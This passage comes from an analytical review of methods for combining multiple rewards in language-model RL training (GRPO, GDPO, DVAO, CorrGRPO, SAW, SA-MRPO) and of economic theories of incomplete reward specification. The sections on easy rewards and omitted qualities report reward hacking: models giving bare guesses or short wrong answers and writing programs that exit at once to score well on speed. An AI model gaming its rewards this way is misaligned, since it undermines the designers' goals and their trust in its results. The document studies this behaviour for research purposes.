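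The GDPO method normalises each reward separately and then adds the results. The better output gets +0.71 if it scores higher on one reward and +1.41 if it scores higher on both. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole training batch so that they do not grow with the number of rewards. Apart from this rescaling, its formula is the same as that of MO-GRPO, which appeared a few months earlier with a different justification.

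The benefit has limits. When one reward scores three outputs 1, 1 and 0 and the other scores them 0, 0 and 1, Liu and colleagues' own formula makes the two sets of normalised scores cancel out, so every advantage is zero. They nevertheless claim that GDPO still distinguishes between the outputs in this case. They also show that GDPO can produce more distinct advantages than the method they compare it with, but that helps only if the extra distinctions matter.

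*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, proves that if an output's scores change but their weighted sum doesn't, its advantage under GRPO stays the same, whereas normalising each score separately can change the advantage. GRPO's behaviour isn't a fault if the weights express what the designer wants, because two outputs with the same weighted sum are then equally good and should get the same advantage.

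Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on *tool calling*, in which a language model writes requests to outside programs. One reward was 1 if the output had the required format and 0 otherwise. The other scored the content of the request from −3 to 3. They trained models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on 4,000 examples, with four outputs per prompt, and averaged the test results over five runs.

| Training | Accuracy, 1.5B model | Correct format, 1.5B model | Accuracy, 3B model | Correct format, 3B model |
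|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% | not reported | not reported |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Ordinary GRPO greatly improved both metrics, and GDPO added 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points. GDPO also did better in most of the paper's comparisons on maths problems with a limit on answer length.

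The version without division is a much more extreme case of one metric improving alone. Its accuracy rose almost as much as with ordinary GRPO, but it stopped producing the correct format altogether. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Spread within a group cannot explain why the result differs from ordinary GRPO, because skipping the division does not change each reward's correlation with the advantage.

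The balance between prompts may explain it. Suppose the outputs to one prompt differ only in format, and half have the correct format. The outputs to another prompt differ only in content, with half scoring 3 and half scoring −3. GRPO gives advantages of +1 and −1 on both prompts. The version without division gives +0.5 and −0.5 on the first and +3 and −3 on the second, so differences in content would count six times as much as differences in format. Scoring content from 0 to 1 would test this conjecture.

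Skipping the division does not always do this much harm. In the Japanese experiment, Llama trained with Dr. GRPO scored 0.63 for accuracy and 0.77 for readability, a more balanced result than with GRPO.

Other researchers have since used GDPO's normalisation. *Two is better than one* (2026) compared adding two rewards before normalising with normalising each reward before adding, in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy peaked early and then drifted down when the rewards were added first, but stayed at its peak when they were normalised first. The final advantages had about the same spread in both versions, so larger updates cannot explain the difference. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) trained an image generator on faithfulness to the prompt and on a score for human preference. Training on either reward alone made the other worse, whereas training on both with GDPO raised faithfulness by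 10.5 per cent and the preference score by 3.5 per cent. Training on faithfulness alone for the same number of steps raised it by only 6.8 per cent, so adding the preference reward seems to have improved faithfulness too.

### What normalising costs

Normalising a reward enlarges small differences between outputs, even meaningless ones. Suppose four translations score 0.650, 0.651, 0.649 and 0.650 for accuracy. After normalisation, the second gets +1.41 and the third −1.41. If the scorer is only reliable to within a hundredth of a point, these differences are noise, yet they count as much as a real difference in readability. Under GRPO the same noise would hardly matter, because the readability scores would dominate the total.

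*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, in training on one reward, the minimum error in the estimated update is inversely proportional to the variance of the scores. Halving the scores' standard deviation therefore quadruples the minimum error if nothing else changes. The same reasoning should apply to each reward that MO-GRPO or GDPO divides by its own standard deviation.

Normalising can also discard a priority that the designer built into the scale. In the tool-calling task, the content reward had a range six times as wide as the format reward, which a designer might have chosen on purpose. Liu and colleagues' method lets the designer restore the priority by weighting each normalised reward. MO-GRPO weights all the normalised rewards equally, which Ichihara and colleagues concede may be unsuitable when safety matters more than style, or when one score is less reliable than another.

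*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that four attempts to use variants of GDPO failed to beat a simpler baseline. It attributes the failures partly to secondary rewards diluting the signal for correct answers, and recommends counting those rewards only when the answer is correct. One of the runs crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so they are weak evidence against the method.

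As with the dean's three scores, correlated rewards still have too much influence after normalisation. If two of three rewards correlate at 0.9 with each other and not at all with the third, each of those two correlates at 0.87 with the advantage, while the third correlates at only 0.46. Adding a second score for something the designer already measures therefore reduces the influence of every other goal on training.

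Normalising cannot remove a conflict between the rewards either. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO is still a form of implicit weighting, in which conflicting rewards can interfere with each other. Ichihara and colleagues found such a conflict when they combined a reward model that tends to prefer long answers with a reward for matching the length of a reference answer. GRPO raised Qwen's reward-model score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. With MO-GRPO the scores were 5.51 and 0.44, close to their starting values. The researchers consider staying near the original model the right outcome when both rewards matter, but it also means that training improved neither score much.

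### Two later methods

Two methods from 2026 respond to these criticisms by accounting for the correlations between rewards. *DVAO* (Dynamic Variance-adaptive Advantage Optimization; Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward and then weights it by its standard deviation in the group. Jiang, Song and colleagues reason that a reward with more spread carries a stronger learning signal.

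Multiplying a normalised reward by its standard deviation undoes the normalisation, however. What remains is the original score minus its average. Adding these up gives the same centred total as in GRPO, and DVAO then divides it by the sum of the individual standard deviations:

DVAO advantage = (R − average of R) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

Within a group, DVAO's advantages are therefore GRPO's multiplied by a constant. The reward with five times the spread still correlates at 0.98 with the advantage. Translation B, which is accurate but hard to read, gets an advantage of −0.67 under DVAO, compared with −0.78 under GRPO and 0 under MO-GRPO.

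*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) also keeps GRPO's centred total, but divides it by the square root of the sum of all the correlations between the rewards, including each reward's correlation of 1 with itself. Duplicating a single reward doubles both the total and the divisor, so the advantage stays the same. Translation B gets −0.14 and C gets +0.14, so the model still learns to prefer C, the inaccurate translation. Hu and colleagues state in an appendix that their method preserves the direction of GRPO's update for each prompt and changes only its size.

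Neither method corrects the second fault in Liu and colleagues' example. The better output gets +0.71 under DVAO and +0.5 under CorrGRPO, whether it wins on one reward or both. Both methods can still improve training by changing how much each prompt counts. For example, when rewards conflict, their totals vary little, so GRPO divides by a small number and makes a large update. DVAO's divisor does not shrink. But neither formula stops the reward with the widest spread from dominating within a prompt.

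Both papers nevertheless report better results than GRPO. Jiang and colleagues tested tool calling with a 3-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy was 56.7 per cent with DVAO, 52.7 with GDPO and 51.0 with GRPO on the summed rewards. The format was correct in 76.7, 65.9 and 60.5 per cent of cases, respectively. Hu and colleagues used seven rewards to train models to write code, and tested them on four benchmarks. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the average share of problems solved was 51.5 per cent with CorrGRPO, 48.9 with GDPO and 47.3 with GRPO. In the three smaller models, GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 points of each other, and CorrGRPO was ahead by 0.8 to 2.3 points.

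There seems to be no independent comparison of MO-GRPO, GDPO, DVAO and CorrGRPO. The main evidence for each method comes from the paper that proposed it, and results for rival methods conflict between papers. In Liu and colleagues' maths tests, GDPO was usually more accurate than GRPO. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 25.8 per cent of maths problems before training, 13.4 per cent after training with GDPO, and 39.0 per cent after training with GRPO on the summed rewards.

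Another result from Jiang and colleagues suggests that normalisation was not the cause. They also tested a method that normalises each reward and adds the results, like GDPO, but does not rescale across the batch. It solved 38.8 per cent of the maths problems, 25 points more than GDPO. On tool calling with a 7-billion-parameter model, GDPO did better, with 60.1 per cent accuracy against 44.3 per cent. These gaps between two nearly identical formulas are much larger than DVAO's lead over GRPO on the summed rewards, which was only 3 and 5 points in the same two experiments. The main tables report a single trained model for each method, so chance or details of the set-up could account for much of DVAO's lead.

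## Why is the easiest reward learned first, and can weights correct it?

One reward can dominate training even when all the rewards have equally wide scales. Liu and colleagues, who proposed GDPO, also trained language models on maths problems with two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. An answer earned the correctness reward if its final result was right, and the length reward if it had at most 4,000 tokens (the word fragments these models write in). Every token takes computing time, so the length reward works much like a cost target in a public service.

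Three models were trained for 500 steps on 40,000 competition problems, with 16 outputs per problem. In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the length reward nearly reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. Correctness then recovered, more so under GDPO than under GRPO. After about 400 steps of GRPO, correctness began to fall again. The longest answers in each batch also grew sharply, although the average length reward stayed close to perfect.

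### What the shorter answers cost

The table gives the smallest model's accuracy on five sets of maths problems, with the share of answers over 4,000 tokens in brackets.

| Test | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| MATH | 84.3% (35.0%) | 83.6% (1.5%) | 86.2% (0.8%) |
| AMC | 62.0% (67.5%) | 64.5% (3.2%) | 69.0% (2.3%) |
| Minerva | 38.4% (51.4%) | 43.5% (1.7%) | 44.0% (0.3%) |
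| Olympiad | 44.1% (70.1%) | 44.3% (2.6%) | 46.6% (1.9%) |

The loss of accuracy was clearest on AIME, a difficult American school competition. GRPO made most answers short enough but lowered accuracy by 6.7 points. GDPO produced even fewer over-long answers and lost almost no accuracy, so meeting the length limit did not require the loss seen under GRPO.

Judging by AIME alone would exaggerate the loss of accuracy. Accuracy rose on three of the other four tests under GRPO and on all four under GDPO. Average accuracy across the five tests was 51.7 per cent before training, 51.8 per cent after GRPO and 55.0 per cent after GDPO.

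However, these figures compare the trained models with an untrained one. Training on 40,000 problems should raise accuracy anyway, so the fairer comparison is with a model trained on correctness alone, which Liu and colleagues do not report. Such a model might have gained more on the easier tests. In the two larger models, AIME accuracy fell even under GDPO, from 55.4 to 53.1 per cent and from 63.7 to 56.9 per cent. Some hard problems may need more than 4,000 tokens, which would make part of the conflict a real trade-off.

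### Why the easy reward comes first

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model already does some of the time. If a share *p* of the outputs to a problem earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) derives that GRPO in effect weights each problem by this number. This weight is 0.50 when half the outputs succeed, 0.14 when 2 per cent succeed, and zero when all succeed or all fail.

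If a model solves a problem 2 per cent of the time, a group of 16 outputs has a 72 per cent chance of containing no correct answer. When that happens, the correctness reward provides no information about that problem. But if some of the wrong answers are short, the length reward is still higher for them, so training makes short wrong answers more likely.

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, show how success on one goal can also hold back another. In their smallest example, a program must learn the right action in each of two situations. A parameter shared by both situations favours one action over the other, so adjusting it for one situation hurts the other. If J₁ and J₂ are the success rates, J₁ changes at the rate

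2x² − xy, where x = J₁(1 − J₁) and y = J₂(1 − J₂)

Swapping x and y gives the rate for J₂. If the program succeeds 50 per cent of the time in the first situation and 10 per cent in the second, the rates are +0.10 for J₁ and −0.006 for J₂. The stronger skill improves and the weaker one gets slightly worse, although both have equal weight. Even without interference, a skill with a 10 per cent success rate improves about an eighth as fast as one with a 50 per cent success rate.

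When Schaul and colleagues instead trained the program on the correct actions, these plateaus disappeared. The delay arises because the program learns from its own attempts, and a weak program produces few good ones. The formula doesn't apply exactly to length and correctness, because these are scores for the same answer, whereas the two goals Schaul and colleagues studied concern separate situations.

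An easy reward here is one that the model already earns fairly often, which may not be the one that looks simplest to the designer. In the tool-calling task, the model learned correct content before correct formatting, although formatting looks easier. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found that the content score levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while the format score stayed near zero until then. The untrained model rarely used the required format, and the content score had the wider range.

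### Why lower weights changed little

The obvious correction is to lower the weight on the length reward. Liu and colleagues tried this with a 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. They also tried giving the length reward only for correct answers. The table shows the results on AIME.

| Which answers can earn the length reward | Length weight | GRPO accuracy | GRPO over-long | GDPO accuracy | GDPO over-long |
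|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 55.4% | 85.6% | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| All | 1 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| All | 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| All | 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| All | 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |
| Correct only | 1 | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| Correct only | 0.5 | 56.5% | 43.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| Correct only | 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

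Halving the weight hardly changed the share of over-long answers, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that weights do not reliably set priorities when one goal is much easier than the other. Still, accuracy under GRPO rose with each reduction in the weight, by 3.1 points in all, so the weight had some effect even when answer lengths barely changed.

A weight sets how much accuracy is worth giving up for a shorter answer, which explains much of this. At a length weight of 0.5, a short answer gets more reward on average than a long one unless the long one is over 50 percentage points more likely to be right. Few problems benefit that much from a longer answer. Even at 0.25, the gain has to be 25 points. A designer willing to lose at most five points of accuracy to keep an answer short would need a weight of 0.05. Liu and colleagues tested nothing below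 0.25, so their experiment is weaker evidence against weights than it seems.

On some problems, GRPO also cancels the weight given to the length reward. If all 16 answers are wrong, their total rewards differ only because of the length reward. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives the same advantages whether that reward has a weight of 1 or 0.01. GDPO avoids this by applying the weights after normalising.

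*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model can give either a quick answer, which is always short but right only 10 per cent of the time, or a careful one, which is right 91 per cent of the time but short only 10 per cent of the time. When correctness and brevity are weighted equally, the quick answer earns 1.10 on average and the careful one 1.01. The paper proves that GRPO's average updates then lead to the quick answer from any starting point, even if the model begins with nine careful answers for every quick one.

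In this example, any length weight below 0.9 gives the careful answer the higher reward. When the careful answer cannot be both right and short, this limit equals its success rate. If that rate is 0.05 on a harder problem, the weight has to be below 0.05. A weight that works on easy problems can therefore be far too high for hard ones, and the same can happen when moving from a strong model to a weak one.

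This fits what Li and colleagues observed in models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. Lowering the weight on the easy reward delayed the collapse in correctness but didn't prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another. Some models learned to reply with a bare guess, or to write programs that scored well for speed by exiting at once. One model with a brevity limit of 200 tokens answered a division problem in eight tokens and got it wrong. A 200-token limit leaves far less room for working than the 4,000 tokens in Liu and colleagues' experiment, which probably explains why these losses were much larger.

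### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

A designer can instead give the easy reward only when the output also meets the criterion for the hard one. With both weights at 1, this changes the total only for answers that meet the easy criterion but not the hard one.

| Answer | Ordinary sum | Length reward only if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Right and short | 2 | 2 |
| Right but too long | 1 | 1 |
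| Wrong but short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and too long | 0 | 0 |

With the ordinary sum, a short wrong answer gets the same reward as a long correct one. Lowering the length weight gives the long correct answer a higher reward, but a short wrong answer still gets more than a long wrong one. Under the conditional rule, a short wrong answer gets no reward, so the model gains nothing by giving up early on a problem it cannot solve.

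With the conditional reward at full weight, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, above the untrained model's 55.4 per cent. The share of over-long answers also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent, because the rule no longer penalises length in wrong answers. That share is far below the untrained model's 85.6 per cent, but too high for anyone who needs a firm limit on cost.

The benefit of the conditional reward is less clear for GRPO. At full weight, it gave 53.3 per cent accuracy, with 29.2 per cent of answers too long. An ordinary length reward at a weight of 0.25 gave the same accuracy with only 4.9 per cent too long. Lowering the conditional reward's weight to 0.25 raised accuracy to 56.8 per cent, but half the answers then exceeded the limit.

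Adding a reward that is easy to earn does not always reduce performance on the main one. Liu and colleagues also used the conditional length reward when training a 7-billion-parameter model to write code, and then added a reward for programs that run without errors. On the CodeContests benchmark under GDPO, this addition cut the share of faulty programs from 13.2 to 2.5 per cent. The share of tests passed hardly changed, from 65.8 to 65.6 per cent, while the share of over-long answers rose from 14.3 to 15.8 per cent.

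Li and colleagues report a much larger benefit from a similar rule. With a reward for brevity included, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with their rule solved 58.1 per cent of problems at least once in four attempts, against 22.0 per cent with an ordinary sum of the rewards. Its answers were still 44 per cent shorter than after training on correctness alone. To choose which reward to protect, their method briefly trains the model on each reward separately and picks the one that changes the model least, on the theory that rewards with an easy shortcut cause large changes. It picked correctness in every setting they tested, though a designer would usually already know to protect correctness.

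### What a mastered reward still does

A reward is *saturated* when nearly every output already earns it, so that it no longer distinguishes between outputs. Under GRPO, a saturated 0/1 reward loses most of its influence without any correction. If 99 per cent of outputs are short enough and half are correct, the length and correctness rewards have standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.50. If the two rewards are uncorrelated, the length reward then has a correlation of only 0.20 with the advantage. The drawback is that the reward then does little to maintain the behaviour. *MCPO* (2026) reports that models drift on prompts they have already mastered.

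GDPO preserves more of a saturated reward's influence. If one of 16 answers is too long, normalising gives it −3.87 for length and each of the others +0.26. In that group, length counts as much as correctness. This is useful if the limit matters and the answer did exceed it, but harmful if the remaining differences are only scoring noise.

The scores below come from an example by He and colleagues. The model has mastered one reward and is just starting to learn another, and only output A shows any progress on the second.

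| Output | Mastered reward | New reward | GRPO advantage | GDPO, before rescaling | GRPO with SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.00 | +0.32 | +1.73 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.00 | +1.63 | +0.84 | −0.56 |
| C | 0.97 | 0.00 | −0.82 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| D | 0.97 | 0.00 | −0.82 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

GRPO and GDPO both favour B most because it scores a few hundredths higher on a metric that is already close to its maximum. If that difference is noise, training misses the first sign of progress on the new reward.

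### Weights that follow progress

Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting (SAW), a method from He and colleagues, recalculates the weights at every step. It makes each reward's weight proportional to the ratio of that reward's standard deviation across the batch to its average. If the four outputs are treated as the whole batch, the mastered reward gets 1.2 per cent of the weight and the new one 98.8 per cent, so A ranks first. For a 0/1 reward with success rate *p*, the ratio is √((1 − *p*)/*p*), which is 0.1 at 99 per cent success and 1 at 50 per cent.

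In the tool-calling task, the format score levelled off sooner with SAW, but the effect on test accuracy was small.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with SAW | GDPO | GDPO with SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 32.6% | 33.5% | 33.8% | 34.0% |
| 3 billion parameters | 36.3% | 36.4% | 35.6% | 36.6% |

In a second experiment, one model wrote summaries and another scored them from 0 to 10 for quality and for conciseness. SAW raised the combined score from 18.20 to 18.80 with GRPO and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO. The scoring model supplied both the training rewards and the final scores, so the test could not detect summaries that only exploited its biases. Neither reward saturated, so correcting for saturation cannot explain these gains.

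SAW adds less than 3 per cent to training time, while a rival method that compares the rewards' effects on the model's parameters added about 160 to 190 per cent. He and colleagues tested only two rewards at a time. They also point out that adding a constant to a score changes its weight. When half the outputs succeed, a reward of 1 or 2 points has a third of the ratio of a reward of 0 or 1, although both contain the same information. SAW also cannot distinguish noise from rare but serious failures. A safety reward that 99 per cent of outputs earn would lose most of its weight, even if the remaining 1 per cent were dangerous.

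Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, measure saturation directly. Their method, SA-MRPO, normalises each reward as GDPO does and then multiplies its weight by

(1 − *s*)^γ

Here *s* is the reward's batch average as a fraction of its possible range, and the designer chooses γ. When γ is 0, the method is the same as GDPO. Larger values give nearly mastered rewards less influence.

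Suppose length is 95 per cent saturated and correctness 50 per cent, and an answer has normalised scores of +1.5 for length and −0.5 for correctness. GDPO adds the scores to get +1.0 and reinforces the answer. With γ at 0.75, the weighted sum is 1.5 × 0.11 − 0.5 × 0.59 = −0.14, so training discourages the answer. The weighted sum changes sign at γ = ln 3 ÷ ln 10, or about 0.48.

Across three training set-ups and five maths tests, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons. It also gave more over-long answers in 10 of them, though never above 1.7 per cent. Each result came from a single training run. A stricter experiment used two or three runs per method and a length reward that began to fall after 1,024 tokens and reached zero at 2,048.

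| Training | AIME accuracy | Average accuracy, four tests | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 8.3% | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 22.2% | 42.6% | 487 |
| SAW | 25.6% | 47.4% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 28.3% | 49.9% | 856 |

SA-MRPO did best among the trained models, but its lead of 2.5 points over SAW is close to the variation between runs. The GRPO runs also used a format reward and a penalty for drifting from the original model, so their results are not directly comparable. Every method scored at least 21 points below the untrained model on AIME. SA-MRPO matched the untrained model's average only because gains on the easier tests offset that loss.

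Part of the improvement over GDPO came from accepting longer answers. As γ rose from 0.25 to 1, the average correctness reward rose from 0.476 to 0.540, while the length reward fell from 0.986 to 0.899. Wang and colleagues did not test GDPO with a lower fixed weight on length, which might have produced a similar improvement, so it is unclear how much the changing weights contributed beyond making length less important overall.

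SA-MRPO also depends on an accurate estimate of how much room for improvement is left. When the researchers set the length reward to zero for a random 30 per cent of answers, correctness fell by 2.1 points with SA-MRPO at γ = 0.75, by 2.3 with SAW and by 5.9 with GDPO, in single runs. Under this corruption, a perfectly mastered length reward appears only 70 per cent saturated and keeps 41 per cent of its weight. A reward that can never rise above 30 per cent of its range causes a similar problem even without noise, because it keeps most of its weight throughout training.

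## What happens to qualities that no metric covers?

In the training experiments described so far, the neglected quality usually had its own reward, even if that reward had too little influence. Many qualities have no reward or metric. An office may never score its clerks on courtesy, and designers may not think of a quality until it is missing.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function, the rule that assigns rewards to a program's actions, with a contract between an employer and a worker. A complete contract, which would state the pay for every action in every situation, is practically impossible to write because people cannot foresee every situation, drafting takes effort and courts cannot verify everything. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. Designers overlook things, engineering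 costs money, and nobody knows how to turn some goals into a reward that a program can learn from. Employers and designers may also leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example from earlier work on AI safety, in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. Someone then puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on boxes. A human worker with the same contract would walk around the vase. They explain that a human contract also contains implied terms, which come from law and custom. A worker who broke the vase might have to pay for it, lose the job or feel guilty.

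They suspect that AI systems will also need some way to consult outside norms. A fixed list of norms would not be enough, because the right action depends on the circumstances. For example, breaking a vase is acceptable if the boxes contain equipment for urgent surgery.

They also apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for weak incentives to self-driving cars. Engineers can easily reward a car for arriving quickly, but not for cooperating with other drivers to keep traffic moving. The car may therefore drive better overall with a weaker reward for speed.

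Unlike the box-carrying robot, language models learn from human writing before any reward training starts. They probably pick up many implied terms that way, so a quality may still influence their behaviour even if no reward covers it. Two theories make opposite assumptions about whether the agent has any implied terms.

### An agent with no implied terms

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the world as a list of attributes, all of which the designer wants to increase. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, so raising any attribute leaves less room to raise the others. The agent's reward depends on only some of the attributes, and the agent maximises this reward within the constraint.

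Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the reward ends at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, and earn more reward.

The designer may still be better off than at the start. If the example office rewards only speed, all 100 hours go to speed, which scores 100, while accuracy scores 0. With equal weights, the total rises from 89.4 to 100, because the office also gained 60 hours. Splitting the 100 hours evenly would have raised the total to 141.4.

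Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate a worse case with a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four scores can total at most 100. The reward covers only revenue and engagement quality. The table shows one possible path, in which the two rewarded scores rise together while the other two fall together.

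| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Total reward | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| Midway | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| End | 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The reward rises throughout, but the total value rises and then falls below its starting point. A designer would get the best outcome by stopping the system midway. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among several that discuss limiting optimisation to reduce the risk from a flawed objective.

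The second theorem gives the conditions under which optimisation must eventually push total value below any level one cares to name. One condition is that, for any level of value, the achievable outcomes worth at least that much form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The other is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the first condition holds when three things are true:

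- An attribute's *sensitivity*, the value gained per unit of the constraint used up, never rises as the attribute increases and eventually shrinks to zero.
- The attributes contribute separately to total value and to the constraint.
- Raising an attribute by one unit always uses at least some fixed amount of the constraint.

Suppose speed and accuracy must add up to zero, and a level *s* of either is worth 1 − e^(−*s*). When both are 0, their total value is 0. At speed 3 and accuracy −3 the total is −18, and at speed 5 and accuracy −5 it is −146. If accuracy cannot fall below −3, the loss stops at 18. The theorem therefore predicts a disastrous loss only when a quality can become disastrously bad. The content example does not fit the theorem, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that it does. Because its sum of squares is limited, fully optimising revenue and engagement ends at a total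 of 14.1, and no achievable outcome is worth less than −20.

In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one reviewer wrote that the paper relies heavily on its assumptions that attributes always increase value and always use up the constraint. These assumptions imply that lowering one attribute always makes room for another. But in an office where lost files slow down the work, careless filing frees no time. The theorems therefore do not cover complements, such as careful filing and speed in this office.

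### Remedies for the omitted attributes

One remedy is to forbid the agent from changing any omitted attribute, so that every gain in reward is a real gain. In the office example, this rule would produce the stalled result from the start of the report, with a total of 134.2. That is much better than 100, but the rule also prevents accuracy from rising.

The rule is hard to apply when the designer cannot list the omitted attributes. Another reviewer pointed out that it can also cause harm when the world changes on its own. For example, if the height of a growing tree is an omitted attribute, the agent has to keep cutting the tree back to hold its height constant.

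Another remedy is to keep changing the reward. At each review, the designer rewards the attributes with the highest sensitivity. In the stalled office, one more hour would add more to accuracy than to speed, so the manager would reward accuracy until the two gains were equal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this raises total value if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world little between reviews. If the agent might destroy a lot of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in reward, the safest choice is to switch the agent off immediately.

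Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. If the designer always rewards the most and least sensitive attributes and the agent holds the others constant, the process converges on the best possible outcome. The proof assumes that attributes have diminishing returns and that raising an attribute never reduces the resources needed.

The reviewer with the tree example objected that a designer who knew the sensitivities would know the true goal and could simply reward that. This is a serious objection to the proofs but a weaker one to regular reviews, because a manager may notice that accuracy now matters most without being able to write a formula for everything the office should achieve.

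### An agent with some implied terms

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an agent that acts partly on the designer's real priorities. The agent's work has *N* qualities, and the evaluation covers only *K* of them. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among the qualities. Each quality depends only on the effort spent on it, and each additional unit of effort improves it less.

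The designer gives quality *i* a true weight wᵢ, and the evaluation gives each covered quality a weight rᵢ. The effective weights are then

covered quality: λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ

uncovered quality: (1 − λ)wᵢ

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation, rather than the designer's priorities, determines the agent's behaviour. The term (1 − λ)wᵢ plays the same role as a teacher's satisfaction from unrewarded work in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

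The paper's *distortion index* is a quality's effective weight divided by its true weight. It is 1 − λ for every uncovered quality and higher for every covered one. The main proposition is that uncovered qualities get less effort than they would under the best split, as long as every quality gets some effort. If an uncovered quality got at least its best share, every other quality would too, because its index is at least as high, and the covered qualities would get more than their best shares. The total would then be more than the agent's budget allows.

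The example office meets these assumptions. Suppose both metrics have a true weight of 1, and the evaluation covers only speed, also with a weight of 1.

| λ | Hours on speed | Hours on accuracy | Speed | Accuracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (best split) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 141.4 |
| 0.1 | 55.2 | 44.8 | 74.3 | 66.9 | 141.2 |
| 0.5 | 80.0 | 20.0 | 89.4 | 44.7 | 134.2 |
| 0.9 | 99.0 | 1.0 | 99.5 | 10.0 | 109.5 |

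Accuracy gets less than its best share in the last three rows, as the proposition predicts. But accuracy scored 44.7 before the office gained its 60 hours, so it rises when λ is 0.1, stays the same at 0.5 and falls at 0.9. The proposition therefore predicts that an uncovered quality will be neglected, but not whether it will get worse over time, as the unpublished aspects of care did in American nursing homes.

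Wang and Huang call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug", but in this example the loss is only about 0.1 per cent when λ is 0.1. They propose estimating λ by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation, but report no estimate and no experiments.

### Where the proof stops

Wang and Huang chose basic assumptions that no alignment researcher should deny, such as finite resources and incomplete evaluation. However, the proof also relies on the formula for effective weights and assumes that each quality is produced separately, both of which are easier to doubt. When the budget is fixed and each quality is produced separately, effort on one quality always takes effort away from another, so the model leaves out complements.

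Suppose instead that hours spent organising files raise speed and accuracy equally, while courtesy takes separate hours. All three have a true weight of 1, the evaluation covers only speed with a weight of 1, and λ is 0.5. The best split of 100 hours is 80 on files and 20 on courtesy, but the office spends 90 and 10. Accuracy scores 94.9 even though the evaluation doesn't cover it, compared with 89.4 under the best split. Only courtesy scores lower, at 31.6 instead of 44.7. Wang and Huang accept that an uncovered quality can "free-ride" on effort put into a covered one, but argue that this weakens the distortion without removing it. In this example, that is true only of courtesy.

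With a fixed budget, whether a covered quality gets too little effort depends on how its index compares with the others. Wang and Huang's corollary that a covered quality gets too little effort whenever its evaluation weight is below its true weight is therefore wrong as stated. In the two-metric office with λ at 0.5, the corollary implies that lowering the evaluation weight on speed to 0.8 would leave speed with too little effort. Speed still gets about 76 hours, well above its best share of 50, because accuracy has an even lower index.

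Wang and Huang also argue that one overall score could not cover everything, because a single number gives the agent only one dimension of feedback and leaves nearly all qualities uncontrolled. But the agent in their own model maximises a single number, a weighted sum of all the qualities. If an overall score gave every quality its true weight, the agent would divide its effort perfectly. Such a score is hard to build in practice, because people who compare whole answers may overlook some qualities or overrate others.

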